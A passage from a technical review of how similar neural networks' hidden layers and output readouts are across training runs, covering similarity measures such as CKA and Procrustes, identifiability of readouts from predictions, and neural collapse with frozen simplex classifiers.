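Ding and colleagues proposed judging a measure by whether its distances correlate with differences in what networks can do. They first deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the change according to each measure exceeded the difference between two training seeds. Procrustes distance reached that point after about 85% of the components were deleted, when the accuracy of a sentence-sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 70%. CKA reached it at 97%, when the probe's accuracy was 63% (guessing gives 50%). Projection-weighted CCA was the most sensitive, reaching it at about 55%, when the probe's accuracy was 75%.

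They then took the best network in each set and checked whether networks further from it also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT's seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
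| BERT's seed for fine-tuning | Sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seed of a CIFAR-10 network | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | Not computable |

Procrustes is near the top in every row, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for better measures. The last row is the most relevant to agreement between runs because it compares 100 image classifiers that differ only in their seed. In that row, neither measure gives a useful indication of how differently the classifiers handle corrupted images.

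*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures and six tests. Five of the tests use only the last hidden layer, and the sixth compares different layers of the same network. Linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for models of graphs. Jaccard similarity did best for image models.

One of the tests trains ten networks from different seeds and correlates the similarity of each pair's hidden layers with how closely their predicted probabilities agree. For an 18-layer ResNet on 100 ImageNet classes, the rank correlation was 0.36 for Jaccard similarity, 0.30 for CKA, 0.24 for Procrustes, 0.21 for SVCCA and 0.13 for projection-weighted CCA. The highest figure, 0.45, came from Li and colleagues' greedy matching of single units. For BERT on film reviews, Jaccard reached 0.54 and CKA 0.48, but projection-weighted CCA was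 −0.32, so pairs with higher scores tended to disagree more in their predictions. Klabunde and colleagues note that predictions can differ because of the readout as well as the hidden layer. These correlations may therefore be weak partly because readouts differ in ways that no measure of the hidden layer could detect.

More recent work mostly argues against relying on a single score. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that a rise in one measure does not imply that every aspect of the geometry is converging. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two layers can rank all distances between inputs in the same order, and so pass a neighbour-overlap test, but fail a CKA-based one.

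### From similar layers to similar readouts

Suppose the score at the last hidden layer is perfect. A CKA of 1 or a Procrustes distance of 0 means that a rotation, a uniform scaling and a shift turn A's activations into B's. Canonical correlations that all equal 1 imply some linear map plus a shift, provided the layers have the same number of dimensions. Either way, h_B = Mh_A + c for some matrix M and vector c on the inputs tested, and B's logits are

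W_B h_B + b_B = (W_B M) h_A + (W_B c + b_B).

A readout on A can therefore reproduce B's logits exactly. Perfect neighbour overlap does not guarantee this, because a nonlinear change can also preserve the neighbours.

Although such a readout exists, A may not have learned it. A's own weights W_A could differ from W_B M, and the two networks would then generally give different logits. Uniform scaling also leaves every score unchanged. Doubling all of B's activations without changing its readout would double its logits apart from the biases, which usually makes its predictions more confident.

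When the score is imperfect, the map leaves an error e in B's activations, which shifts the logit of a class with weight vector w by w · e. The size of this shift is at most the length of w times the length of e, so a close fit keeps it small if the weights are not too large. Even a small e can still cause serious errors if it lies in a direction that the readout uses. In the example with a CKA of 0.99, the unmatched unit had only 10% of the variance but determined every answer.

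A high CKA at least suggests that a close fit exists, because *Contravariance Theory* shows that high linear CKA implies high similarity by Procrustes and by ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. It also constructs pairs of networks that compute the same function while their CKA tends to zero, so a low score does not rule out a map that lets B's readout work on A's activations. Testing for such a map requires fitting one on some images, applying B's readout to A's mapped activations, and comparing the logits on other images.

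## What identical predictions determine about the readout

Similarity measures compare hidden layers and leave out the readouts. Another approach is to start from the outputs. Roeder and colleagues proved that if two networks give every class the same probability on every input, and there are enough classes, an invertible linear map turns one network's last hidden layer into the other's. This relationship, called linear equivalence, also links the two readouts.

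### The theorem in a few lines

Suppose both last hidden layers have M units. For one input, let h and h′ be the activations in the two networks, and let w_a and w′_a be the weight vectors of class a. Under softmax, the ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the probabilities are equal, so are these differences, and (leaving out the biases)

(w_a − w_b) · h = (w′_a − w′_b) · h′

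for every input and every pair of classes. Now choose M pairs of classes and stack the weight differences as the rows of two square matrices, D and D′. This gives Dh = D′h′. If both matrices are invertible, then

h′ = Ah, with A = D′⁻¹D.

Substituting Ah for h′ in the first equation gives (w_a − w_b) · h = Aᵀ(w′_a − w′_b) · h. If the activations vary in all M dimensions, this can hold for every input only if the two vectors multiplying h are equal, so

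w′_a − w′_b = (A⁻¹)ᵀ(w_a − w_b).

The matrix A relates the activations, and its inverse transpose relates the weight differences. Biases add only a constant shift to the map between the activations.

In the three-class example from the start, the readout differences between class 1 and the other two classes are (1, −1) and (2, 1) in the original network, and (0.5, −2) and (1, 2) in the stretched one. Computing D′⁻¹D gives the matrix that doubles the first unit and halves the second, which is the stretch. This calculation uses no activations, so when two networks make identical predictions, their readouts alone are enough to align their hidden layers.

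Roeder and colleagues state the theorem with one matrix for the activations and a separate one for the weights. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which each matrix determines the other. Without this link, two networks can have linearly related activations and linearly related weights, and so a CCA score of 1 for both, but still make different predictions.

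### The diversity condition

The proof requires M linearly independent weight differences, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This diversity condition can hold only with at least M + 1 classes. M classes would be enough if the logits were equal, but equal probabilities determine the logits only up to a shift shared by all of them, so one more class is needed. Nielsen and colleagues also require the activations to vary in all M dimensions. Both conditions need to hold in only one of the two networks, because equal predictions then guarantee that they hold in the other.

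Most image classifiers have too few classes to pass this test. With ten classes and 512 hidden units, equal predictions relate at most nine directions in one network's hidden layer to nine in the other's, and leave at least 503 unconstrained. Language models can pass it easily. The smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions in its last hidden layer.

Even when the condition holds, the theorem constrains the readout only weakly, because A can be any invertible matrix. With two hidden units and three classes, the tips of the class vectors form a triangle, and a linear map and a shift can turn any triangle into any other. Identical predictions therefore restrict the lengths and angles in the second network's Gram matrix only by ruling out a triangle that collapses to a line.

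But with a fourth class, if the four vectors form a square in one network, they must form a parallelogram in the other, possibly a long, thin one, because linear maps keep parallel lines parallel. In general, any weighted sum of differences between class vectors that equals zero in one readout must equal zero in the other. The smallest GPT-2 has about 49,000 independent relations of this kind among its token vectors, and one could compare them across runs without pairing up hidden units. A network with ten classes and 512 hidden units usually has none. Where such relations exist, the function the network computes determines them, so two runs share them exactly only if their predictions are exactly equal.

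### Early comparisons of trained models

Separately trained networks never agree exactly, so Roeder and colleagues used CCA or SVCCA to measure how close several kinds of model come to linear equivalence. They reported most results as plots.

The most controlled test was a simulation with 18 classes and a last hidden layer of two units, so the diversity condition was easy to meet. A network of the same design generated the labels, so the trained networks could represent the right answer. Two networks with different random starts reached nearly the maximum average correlation after about 4,000 training steps.

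They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 to take a patch from the top half of an image and pick out the bottom patch from a set of candidates. Here a second network computes a vector for each candidate, in place of fixed class weights. Linear similarity rose during training, with more data, and, for both the activations and the candidate vectors, as they widened the networks from 64 to 8,192 units. This is some evidence that the readout side becomes more alike too, although CCA does not show whether the two sides are related by matching matrices.

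Across the four released sizes of GPT-2, compared on about 2,000 sentences, the last hidden layers were more strongly correlated than any of three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer, but it is weak support. The four models have hidden layers of different widths, which the theorem does not allow, and they are not repeated runs of one design. The last layer is also closest to the shared task of predicting the next token, so it would probably look the most similar anyway.

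### Nearly identical predictions can hide different layers

The natural hope is that nearly equal predictions give nearly linearly equivalent layers. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this is false if one measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input, the KL divergence between probabilities p and p′ is

Σ p(class) × log(p(class) / p′(class)),

and the comparison averages this over inputs. The factor p(class) means that classes with tiny probabilities hardly count. Suppose one network gives three classes probabilities of 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and another swaps the last two. The divergence is only 0.0018. But the logit of class 2 is 2.2 above that of class 3 in the first network and 2.2 below it in the second, and the theorem depends on exactly such differences.

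The proof uses this weakness. In the first network, the vectors of classes 1 to 4 lie in a plane and point east, north, west and south, all with length ρ. The activations for each class are closer in angle to that class's vector than to any other. The second network is the same, except that the vectors of classes 3 and 4 are swapped and the activations of those two classes are rotated to keep the same angle to their own class's vector.

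No linear map can connect the two hidden layers. Such a map would have to leave the activations of classes 1 and 2 unchanged, and a linear map that does this leaves every point in the plane unchanged. But the activations of classes 3 and 4 differ between the two layers.

Now increase ρ without changing the activations. In both networks, the gap between the right logit and the others grows in proportion to ρ, so the probability of the right class approaches 1. For the wrong classes, the log ratio in the KL formula can grow in proportion to ρ, but the probability that multiplies it shrinks exponentially, so their terms vanish. Nielsen and colleagues computed the result for a pair of two-dimensional networks built in this way:

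| Length of the class vectors | KL divergence | Average CCA correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

If each training input has a single label, two networks can therefore both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss while their hidden layers are far from linearly equivalent.

The swap also changes which classes are opposite each other in the readout. Class 1 was opposite class 3 and is now opposite class 4. Both networks have the same set of weight vectors, so a comparison that ignored class labels would show perfect agreement, but their Gram matrices differ when compared class by class.

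### The order of classes in ten CIFAR-10 runs

To see whether training produces such swaps, Nielsen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from ten seeds, with only two units in the last hidden layer. A small second network produced the class vectors. In two dimensions, the classes spread out around a circle, and a plot shows their order.

The arrangement of the classes differed only partly between runs. Automobile and truck were neighbours in all ten, and so were cat and dog. Airplane and bird were neighbours in five runs. In four others frog came between them, and in the remaining run the order differed more. Two given classes have a 2 in 9 chance of being neighbours in a random circular order of ten, so ten out of ten is not luck. The agreement probably comes from the images rather than from a shared internal solution. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that placing very similar classes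 far apart would hurt performance, and that other classes can go in several places equally well.

The two runs they examined most closely had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but truck lay between automobile and ship in one and between automobile and horse in the other, and the average CCA correlation was 0.55. They present this as the theoretical problem arising in practice, which seems too strong because the two networks' predictions were not close. The KL divergence between them was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, about ten thousand times the smallest value in the table. A divergence of 1.13 means that, on a geometric average, the second network gives the classes the first one predicts only about a third as much probability as the first does. The experiment shows that equal performance doesn't fix the arrangement of the classes, but it leaves open whether nearly identical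 predictions would.

Having only two hidden units also makes the problem harder than usual, because each class on a circle has just two neighbours and training determines which classes end up side by side. With nine or more dimensions, all ten class vectors can be equally far apart, as they are in neural collapse, a symmetric state that can appear late in training.

### A distance that counts improbable classes

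Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between predictions that does guarantee similar layers when it is small. It uses log probabilities, so improbable classes count as much as probable ones. For each class, they take the log probability relative to a fixed reference class and divide each network's values by their standard deviation over the inputs. They then subtract one network's scaled values from the other's and measure how much the difference varies from input to input. The distance is essentially the largest such variation over the classes, together with the same calculation with inputs and classes exchanged. Two further terms, with very small weight, compare the standard deviations themselves.

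If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two representations is at most 2Mε. Dissimilarity ranges from 0, when the layers match after rotations and rescalings, to 1. It is computed from logit differences, which are obtained by multiplying the activations by the weight differences. The guarantee is therefore less surprising than it sounds, because it relates two ways of comparing logit differences, but with enough classes it also applies to the hidden layers.

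For the constructed networks with swapped classes, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell to 0.0001, so it detects a difference that the KL divergence misses. Its main weakness is that the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two hidden units but about 0.001 for 512. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, far above the limit even for two units. The bound is also loose. Nielsen and colleagues added noise to the activations of a constructed network until the distance reached 0.25. At that distance the bound permits any dissimilarity up to the maximum, but the actual dissimilarity stayed below 0.1.

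Nielsen and colleagues used the same distance to study width, on an artificial task in which the classes are slices of a disc. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, always with two units in the last hidden layer. As the networks became wider, the average distance and its spread across seeds both fell, and the representations became more similar. This held for 4, 6, 10 and 18 classes. The result agrees with the earlier findings that wider networks have more similar layers, and shows that their predictions also become more similar. Better training could account for part of the effect. They kept only networks with over 90% accuracy, and with 18 classes, too few networks at the two smallest widths passed for those widths to be included.

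### Features that the readout ignores

When there are too few classes, even exactly equal predictions leave much of the hidden layer undetermined. For instance, the spare unit in the earlier examples has zero weight to every class, so it changes the hidden layer but not the logits.

Sevetlidis points out that the spare unit can carry any feature q(x) of the input, so predictions alone cannot determine any property of the hidden layer that changes when such a feature is appended. He calls the set of all feature–readout pairs that compute the same function a fiber.

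The changes can be large by the usual measures. On CIFAR-10, Sevetlidis appended a code for the transformation applied to each image, such as a rotation. A probe's accuracy at identifying the transformation rose from 59.5% to 79.1%, with no change in any prediction. On OfficeHome, a set of pictures in several visual styles, appending the style label raised a style probe's accuracy from 66.7% to 100%. Since he chose the features to produce these effects, the figures illustrate the algebra but aren't evidence of what networks normally learn.

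This is consistent with the identifiability theorem. A feature with zero weight to every class adds a dimension that the weight differences do not span, so the enlarged network fails the theorem's diversity condition. Sevetlidis lists other restrictions that can make a property identifiable again, such as a fixed, small number of hidden units or a training procedure that always picks the same member of the fiber.

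His experiment with trained networks uses Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures labeled as water birds or land birds. With only two classes, the readout constrains a single direction in the hidden layer. He trained a ResNet-18 with five objectives, using ten seeds for each, and selected models with similar accuracy and loss. Average test accuracy ranged only from 87.7% to 89.0%, but the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions with substantial variance, averaged 35.7 under standard training and below 2 for two methods that compress the hidden layer.

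The figures for standard training alone may matter more here. Its ten runs used different seeds but began from the same pretrained weights. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across these runs, while effective rank had a standard deviation of 18.9, more than half its average. We would expect this if accuracy depends on one direction and the rest of the layer is free to vary. However, the runs did not make identical predictions, so some of the variation in effective rank may reflect differences in what they computed.

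### How training chooses among equivalent networks

Training does not select from the fiber at random, and *From Plato to Aristotle* examines what determines the selection. Its theory covers a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another.

The simplest case has one input and one hidden unit, with an incoming weight e and an outgoing weight w. A perfect reconstruction needs ew = 1, which many pairs satisfy. Gradient descent with very small steps never changes e² − w², so a run that starts with e² − w² = 0 ends with e = w = 1, but one that starts with e² − w² = 1.5 ends with e² = 2 and w² = 0.5. More data doesn't remove this difference, but weight decay does, because it penalises e² + w², which is smallest when ew = 1 if the two weights are equal. With several hidden units, each run's starting imbalance stretches its hidden layer differently,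 whereas with weight decay the hidden layers differ between runs only by a rotation.

Simulations supported this. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any sample size agreed on distances between inputs, nearest neighbours or CKA. The test was strict, requiring a CKA of at least 0.99. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably on all three measures from 4,096 examples upwards, where "reliably" means that the share of agreeing pairs is above 90% with 95% confidence. From that size on, runs were reliably linearly equivalent however the networks were trained.

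The paper then studies nonlinear image classifiers trained on CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. The network passes its features through nine units, with values u, and a final matrix W turns u into the outputs. Ten classes can constrain at most nine dimensions, so this design avoids directions in u that don't affect the predictions. Most comparisons used 96 pairs of runs for each training method, with 25,000 or 250,000 images.

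With weight decay, u agreed in all 96 pairs, both on the distances between images (after correcting for overall scale) and on which images are nearest neighbours. This happened at 250,000 images in a first experiment and at both sizes in a second. The researchers had recorded their predictions in advance, and several of the others failed:

| Training of the last two matrices | Prediction | Result |
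|---|---|---|
| Momentum, no weight decay | Neighbours would not agree reliably at either size | They agreed in 96 of 96 pairs at 250,000 images |
| Momentum, small starting weights | Agreement would be reliable at 250,000 images and close to that with weight decay | It fell short on both counts |
| Very small steps, balanced or small starting weights | Distances would agree reliably at both sizes | They did so in one of four cases, small weights with 250,000 images |

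Momentum, a standard method that carries part of each step over into the next, partly explains the second failure. Very small steps conserve the starting imbalance, but momentum doesn't, and it created new imbalance even in runs that began balanced. In the third failure, u still differed between runs by more than the outputs did after the researchers removed the effect of imbalance by calculation, so imbalance can't be the only cause. In the first row, the networks agreed better than the theory predicted. The theory can guarantee that two runs share an image's ten nearest neighbours only if the gap to the next image is large enough, which was true for at most 4.7% of images, so something else must explain why neighbours agreed so widely.

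The agreement also depends on the objective. A separate CIFAR-5m experiment with 500,000 images paired runs trained with two different contrastive losses, which pull matching views of an image together and push other images apart. All 64 pairs disagreed even on nearest neighbours.

These comparisons of u also have a consequence for W. If two runs had identical outputs and the same distances in u up to scale, the map between their u's could only combine a rotation, possibly a reflection, a uniform scaling and a shift. By the inverse-transpose rule, the centred Gram matrices of W would then be equal up to an overall factor. Weight decay brought the distances in u close to this condition in all 96 pairs, which is a good reason to expect similar Gram matrices when runs share a training recipe. But the outputs also differed somewhat between runs, so this expectation still has to be tested on the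 weights.

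## Output weights after long training

Long training is a stronger reason than weight decay to expect similar Gram matrices across runs. It pushes the output weights of many image classifiers towards a single symmetric shape that depends only on the number of classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this process neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*.

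### Training after the errors have gone

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, each with the same number of training images in every class. They used weight decay throughout and trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. Such networks can classify nearly all their training images correctly well before training ends. The terminal phase is the training after that point, while the loss continues to fall. It starts when training accuracy reaches 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet.

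Four changes took place as training went on:

| Property | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Variability collapse | The activations of all training images in a class converge to their mean | Variance within classes relative to variance between them |
| Simplex | The centred class means, and the output weights, approach equal lengths and equal angles | Spread of the lengths, spread of the cosines, and average gap between the cosines and −1/(K − 1) for K classes |
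| Self-duality | Each class's output weights line up with its centred mean | Squared distance between the table of weights and the table of means, both scaled to the same size |
| Nearest mean | The network chooses the class whose mean is closest | Share of test images on which the network and this rule disagree |

Papyan and colleagues prove that if the activations have the first two properties, the best readout for them has the other two, so the four findings are not independent. Test accuracy rose in 18 of 21 cases between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points across all 21.

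The 21 cases are the combinations of dataset and architecture. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, trying 10 or 25 learning rates per combination and keeping the network with the best test accuracy. They did not compare runs from different seeds, but this matters less than usual because the target is known. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) measures the distance between the Gram matrix of a readout and that of the symmetric figure, after scaling both to the same size. If two readouts are each within 0.1 of the figure, they are at most 0.2 from each other, so runs that are close to the target must also be close to each other.

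### The angles of a collapsed readout

The angle follows from the symmetry. Let each of the K weight vectors have length 1, and let every pair have the same cosine c. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is

0 = K + K(K − 1)c,

which gives c = −1/(K − 1). This is also the widest angle that all pairs of K vectors can have at once.

| Classes | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
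| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 4 | −0.333 | 109.5° |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.06° |

For three classes, the vectors point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. For four, they point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. For K classes, the figure is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short, and it needs at least K − 1 dimensions. The three-class readout from the beginning, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), has angles of 90, 135 and 135 degrees. A collapsed readout for the same classes could have the rows (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), with angles of 120 degrees between them.

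Papyan and colleagues measured the weights without centring them. This should make little difference late in training with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the average row to zero. A more serious problem, as with Bullinaria's phoneme vectors, is that random vectors also come close to the target when there are many classes. For 1,000 random weight vectors in a layer of 2,048 units, the average gap between the cosines and the target is only about 0.02.

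### Why regularised training leads to a simplex

Zhu and colleagues explain the simplex with an unconstrained-features model. The model leaves out the images and the earlier layers, and treats the last activations of every training example as free variables, which training adjusts directly along with W and b. It minimises

average loss + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²,

where H lists the activations of all the examples, ‖·‖² is a sum of squares and each λ sets the strength of a penalty. Real training penalises the weights of the earlier layers instead of H, but small weights also keep the activations small.

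At the minimum, all examples of a class share one activation vector. If two of them had different activations, replacing both with their average would lower the penalty, and it could not raise the total loss because the softmax loss is convex in the activation h.

These K vectors produce a table of logits, with a column for each true class and a row for each class's logit. The loss is a convex function of this table, and so is the smallest penalty at which some W and H can produce it. Neither changes if we rename the classes, because every class has the same number of examples. Averaging the table over all renamings therefore cannot increase either one. The averaged table contains only two values, one for the right class and one for every wrong class. With three classes, and after removing the shift that softmax ignores, it has 2a on the diagonal and −a everywhere else.

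The smallest weights that produce such a table make each class's activations a scaled copy of its weights, just as e = w was the smallest solution to ew = 1 in the one-unit autoencoder. Each logit is then proportional to an inner product between two weight vectors, so the Gram matrix of W has the same pattern as the table, with diagonal entries −2 times the off-diagonal ones. The cosine between any two classes' weight vectors is therefore −1/2, which is an angle of 120 degrees.

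Zhu and colleagues prove that the simplex is the only global minimum, apart from rotations, when the classes are balanced and there are at least as many hidden units as classes. If there are more hidden units than classes, the model also has no other local minima where training could get stuck.

The proof covers the simplified model and not a real network, whose activations have to come from images. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-18 on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 with three optimisation methods. They found collapse with all three and concluded that the choice of method doesn't matter. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) takes the opposite position. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. Networks wide enough to memorise these labels still collapsed, which is consistent with the simplified model, which ignores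 the images.

### The same figure for every task

If two readouts with the same number of classes have fully collapsed, their Gram matrices are equal up to scale. Rescaling and a rotation, possibly with a reflection, therefore turn one set of weights into the other. This relation is stronger than the linear equivalence that identical predictions imply, but it covers only the directions that the weights span. Collapsed networks can still behave differently on new images.

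Fully collapsed output weights agree perfectly across training runs by the usual test for recurrence. Five of the seven datasets that Papyan and colleagues used have ten classes, so full collapse also gives all five the same Gram matrix. A network that recognises digits would match one that recognises clothes as closely as it matches a second digit network. Exchanging the rows for "cat" and "truck" within one network would not change the matrix either. Because the matrix treats every pair of classes alike, its recurrence does not show which classes resemble each other. The matrix is determined by the number of classes, their balance and the penalty on large weights, and it also appears when the labels are random.

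Comparing Gram matrices can therefore make two runs look more alike than they are. In a ten-class simplex, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are −0.11. Correlating all 100 entries across two runs would give nearly 1 even if the two networks had learned unrelated tasks. A fairer test would leave out the diagonal and check whether the same pairs of classes depart from −0.11 in the same direction in both runs. Papyan and colleagues report how much the cosines vary from pair to pair, but not which pairs differ most from the rest.

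### Readouts that never train

If the final shape of the readout is known in advance, a network may not need to learn it. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) tested this in *Fix your classifier*, two years before neural collapse was named. They filled W with random perpendicular vectors of equal length, froze it, and trained only the earlier layers, the biases and one overall scale. They also scaled each image's activations to length 1.

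Subtracting the average row from each of K perpendicular rows of equal length gives a simplex, with inner products proportional to 1 − 1/K for a row with itself and −1/K for two different rows. The subtraction doesn't change the softmax output, so a network with this readout is equivalent to one with a fixed simplex readout.

| Data and network | Accuracy with learned readout | Accuracy with frozen readout |
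|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 93.03% | 93.14% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 77.73% | 77.67% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| ImageNet, ShuffleNet | 65.9% | 65.4% |

These are accuracies on validation images. Hoffer and colleagues took the figures for learned readouts from earlier reports and do not report the spread across seeds, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. On CIFAR-10, the network with the frozen readout had a considerably higher training error but did equally well on validation images.

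Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, froze W as a randomly rotated simplex. On balanced CIFAR-10, a ResNet with this frozen readout averaged 92.6% accuracy over three seeds, compared with 93.1% for a learned readout. On imbalanced data, the frozen readout did better when the rarest class had 2% as many images as the most common one (79.5% against 77.6%), but much worse at 0.5% (60.4% against 66.8%). With a different loss function, the frozen readout beat the learned one at 0.5% too, but that comparison changes both the loss and the readout.

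Freezing the readout can hurt performance. *Guiding Neural Collapse* (Markou, Ajanthan and Gould, 2024) compared a learned readout, a frozen simplex, and a simplex that rotates during training to stay as close as possible to the current class means, using five seeds for each. The table gives the median test accuracy after 200 epochs, with the lowest and highest of the five runs in brackets.

| Data and network | Learned | Frozen simplex | Rotating simplex |
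|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.0% (83.2–84.8) | 84.5% (83.7–84.9) | 84.8% (84.3–85.1) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 90.3% (89.1–91.5) | 72.5% (56.9–90.5) | 91.0% (90.6–91.5) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 51.3% (50.4–51.9) | 48.0% (47.7–49.3) | 50.5% (50.2–51.2) |
| CIFAR-100, VGG13 | 67.5% (66.4–68.1) | 62.8% (61.6–63.4) | 67.1% (66.8–67.6) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 60.0% (59.8–60.7) | 61.5% (61.4–62.0) | 65.4% (65.0–65.7) |

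The frozen simplex reduced performance by 3 to 18 points in three of these five cases, and with VGG13 on CIFAR-10 the result depended heavily on the seed. One possible reason is that this simplex gave non-zero weights to only as many hidden units as there were classes. The rotating simplex removed most or all of the drop. Both simplexes have the same angles, so the problem was the frozen simplex's orientation relative to the features, not its shape. On STL-10, a smaller dataset, the rotating simplex did slightly worse than the learned readout.

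### Where the learned structure is

A random readout W contains no information about images, so the earlier layers must learn everything that distinguishes a cat from a truck. They learn to map the images in each class to the direction that W happens to assign to that class. Image classifiers with balanced classes therefore don't need learned structure in their output weights to reach good accuracy.

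Frozen readouts also show that output weights can agree across runs without being learned. If two runs start with the same frozen W, their output weights are identical. If they start with different random simplexes, their weights agree no better than chance until one fits a rotation, yet both runs can be about equally accurate. The results for the rotating simplex suggest that a learned readout mainly contributes a convenient orientation, and there is no reason to expect that orientation to recur between runs.

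A trained readout may still store useful information in W, even if the network could have managed without it. Hoffer and colleagues also trained a small language model with a vocabulary of about 33,000 words, using frozen vectors both to read words in and to score them at the output. Random perpendicular vectors gave much worse results than vectors from word2vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words with similar contexts. With word2vec vectors, the model reached a perplexity of 81.2, compared with 74.1 for the fully trained version (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better). Hoffer and colleagues suspect that the vectors need to reflect how words are related. Because the input vectors were frozen too, it is unclear from this experiment how much of the damage came from the readout.

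### Imbalanced classes and large vocabularies

The language model had 512 hidden units, far too few for the output vectors of 33,000 classes to form a simplex. Some words must therefore have closer output vectors than others, and these are likely to be similar words. Zhu and colleagues state that their analysis does not apply when classes far outnumber dimensions. This is the case for language models, so their readouts can have class similarities that recur across runs, which a collapsed image classifier lacks. However, the number of classes alone does not determine whether a frozen readout works. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, Hoffer and colleagues report the same final accuracy for frozen and learned readouts in networks with 512 and 256 hidden units.

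Class imbalance also breaks the symmetry. When it is extreme, the output vectors of rare classes can merge, which is called minority collapse. Yang and colleagues trace this to the gradient of the loss. Examples of a class pull its weight vector towards their activations, and examples of other classes push it away from theirs. Because a rare class has few examples of its own, its vector is mostly pushed, and two rare classes get nearly the same push, so their vectors end up close together. Someone who found two such vectors close together in every run could wrongly conclude that the network represents the classes as similar, when all they share is being rare.

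### Ordinary training lengths

Training often ends long before a network could collapse. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for collapse while studying a method that discards a trained network's readout and fits a new one on held-out data. This can improve accuracy on groups that are rare in the training data, such as water birds photographed on land. The researchers suspected that collapse on the training images biased the original readout towards the common groups.

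Hill and colleagues tested this on four standard datasets for such problems: Waterbirds, CelebA (photographs of celebrities), CivilComments (online comments) and MultiNLI (pairs of sentences). They used a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and a pretrained BERT for text, with three seeds each. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant. They found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps, and the ratio was not approaching zero even after more than three times as many. They conclude that retraining helps mainly because the held-out data are better balanced across groups.

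For ResNet-50, the measurement used 100,352 activations per image, from 2,048 channels at 49 image positions. A standard ResNet-50 averages over the positions before the readout, so the measurement probably includes variation that the readout never receives. The text figures have a similar problem, since they correspond to the activations of a whole sequence of tokens, while BERT's usual classifier reads only one token's activations. Variation within classes could therefore have shrunk further at the input to the readout than these results suggest.

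Hill and colleagues measured only the activations, not the angles between output weights. Those angles would have been uninformative for three of the four datasets, which have only two classes. Centring two output weight vectors always makes them opposite and equal in length, so every two-class readout forms a perfect simplex, even before training.

### Class similarity before and during collapse

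When collapse is incomplete, some similarity between classes can survive. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) compared distances between ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50 with their distances in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. In the top layers, the correlation rose rapidly in the first five epochs, peaked at 0.6 midway through training and then declined. The network also learned broad categories first. It took 6 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy at distinguishing animals, artefacts and everything else, but 64 epochs to do so for three random groups of the same sizes.

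*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) followed the same process in small transformers trained on artificial languages. In the simplest language, each input described a colour and a shape, and each of the eight combinations had its own label, so the labels gave no information about which inputs shared a colour or shape. Early in training, the last activations nevertheless grouped inputs by shared colour and shape, in some models almost perfectly. By epoch 10,000, this pattern had weakened and the activations had moved towards a simplex. Both stages were clearest in the largest models.

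In a language with a more complex grammar and 16 labels, models with only 8 or 16 dimensions retained more of the early grouping than wider models did. At width 8, part of this was unavoidable because a simplex of 16 classes needs 15 dimensions.

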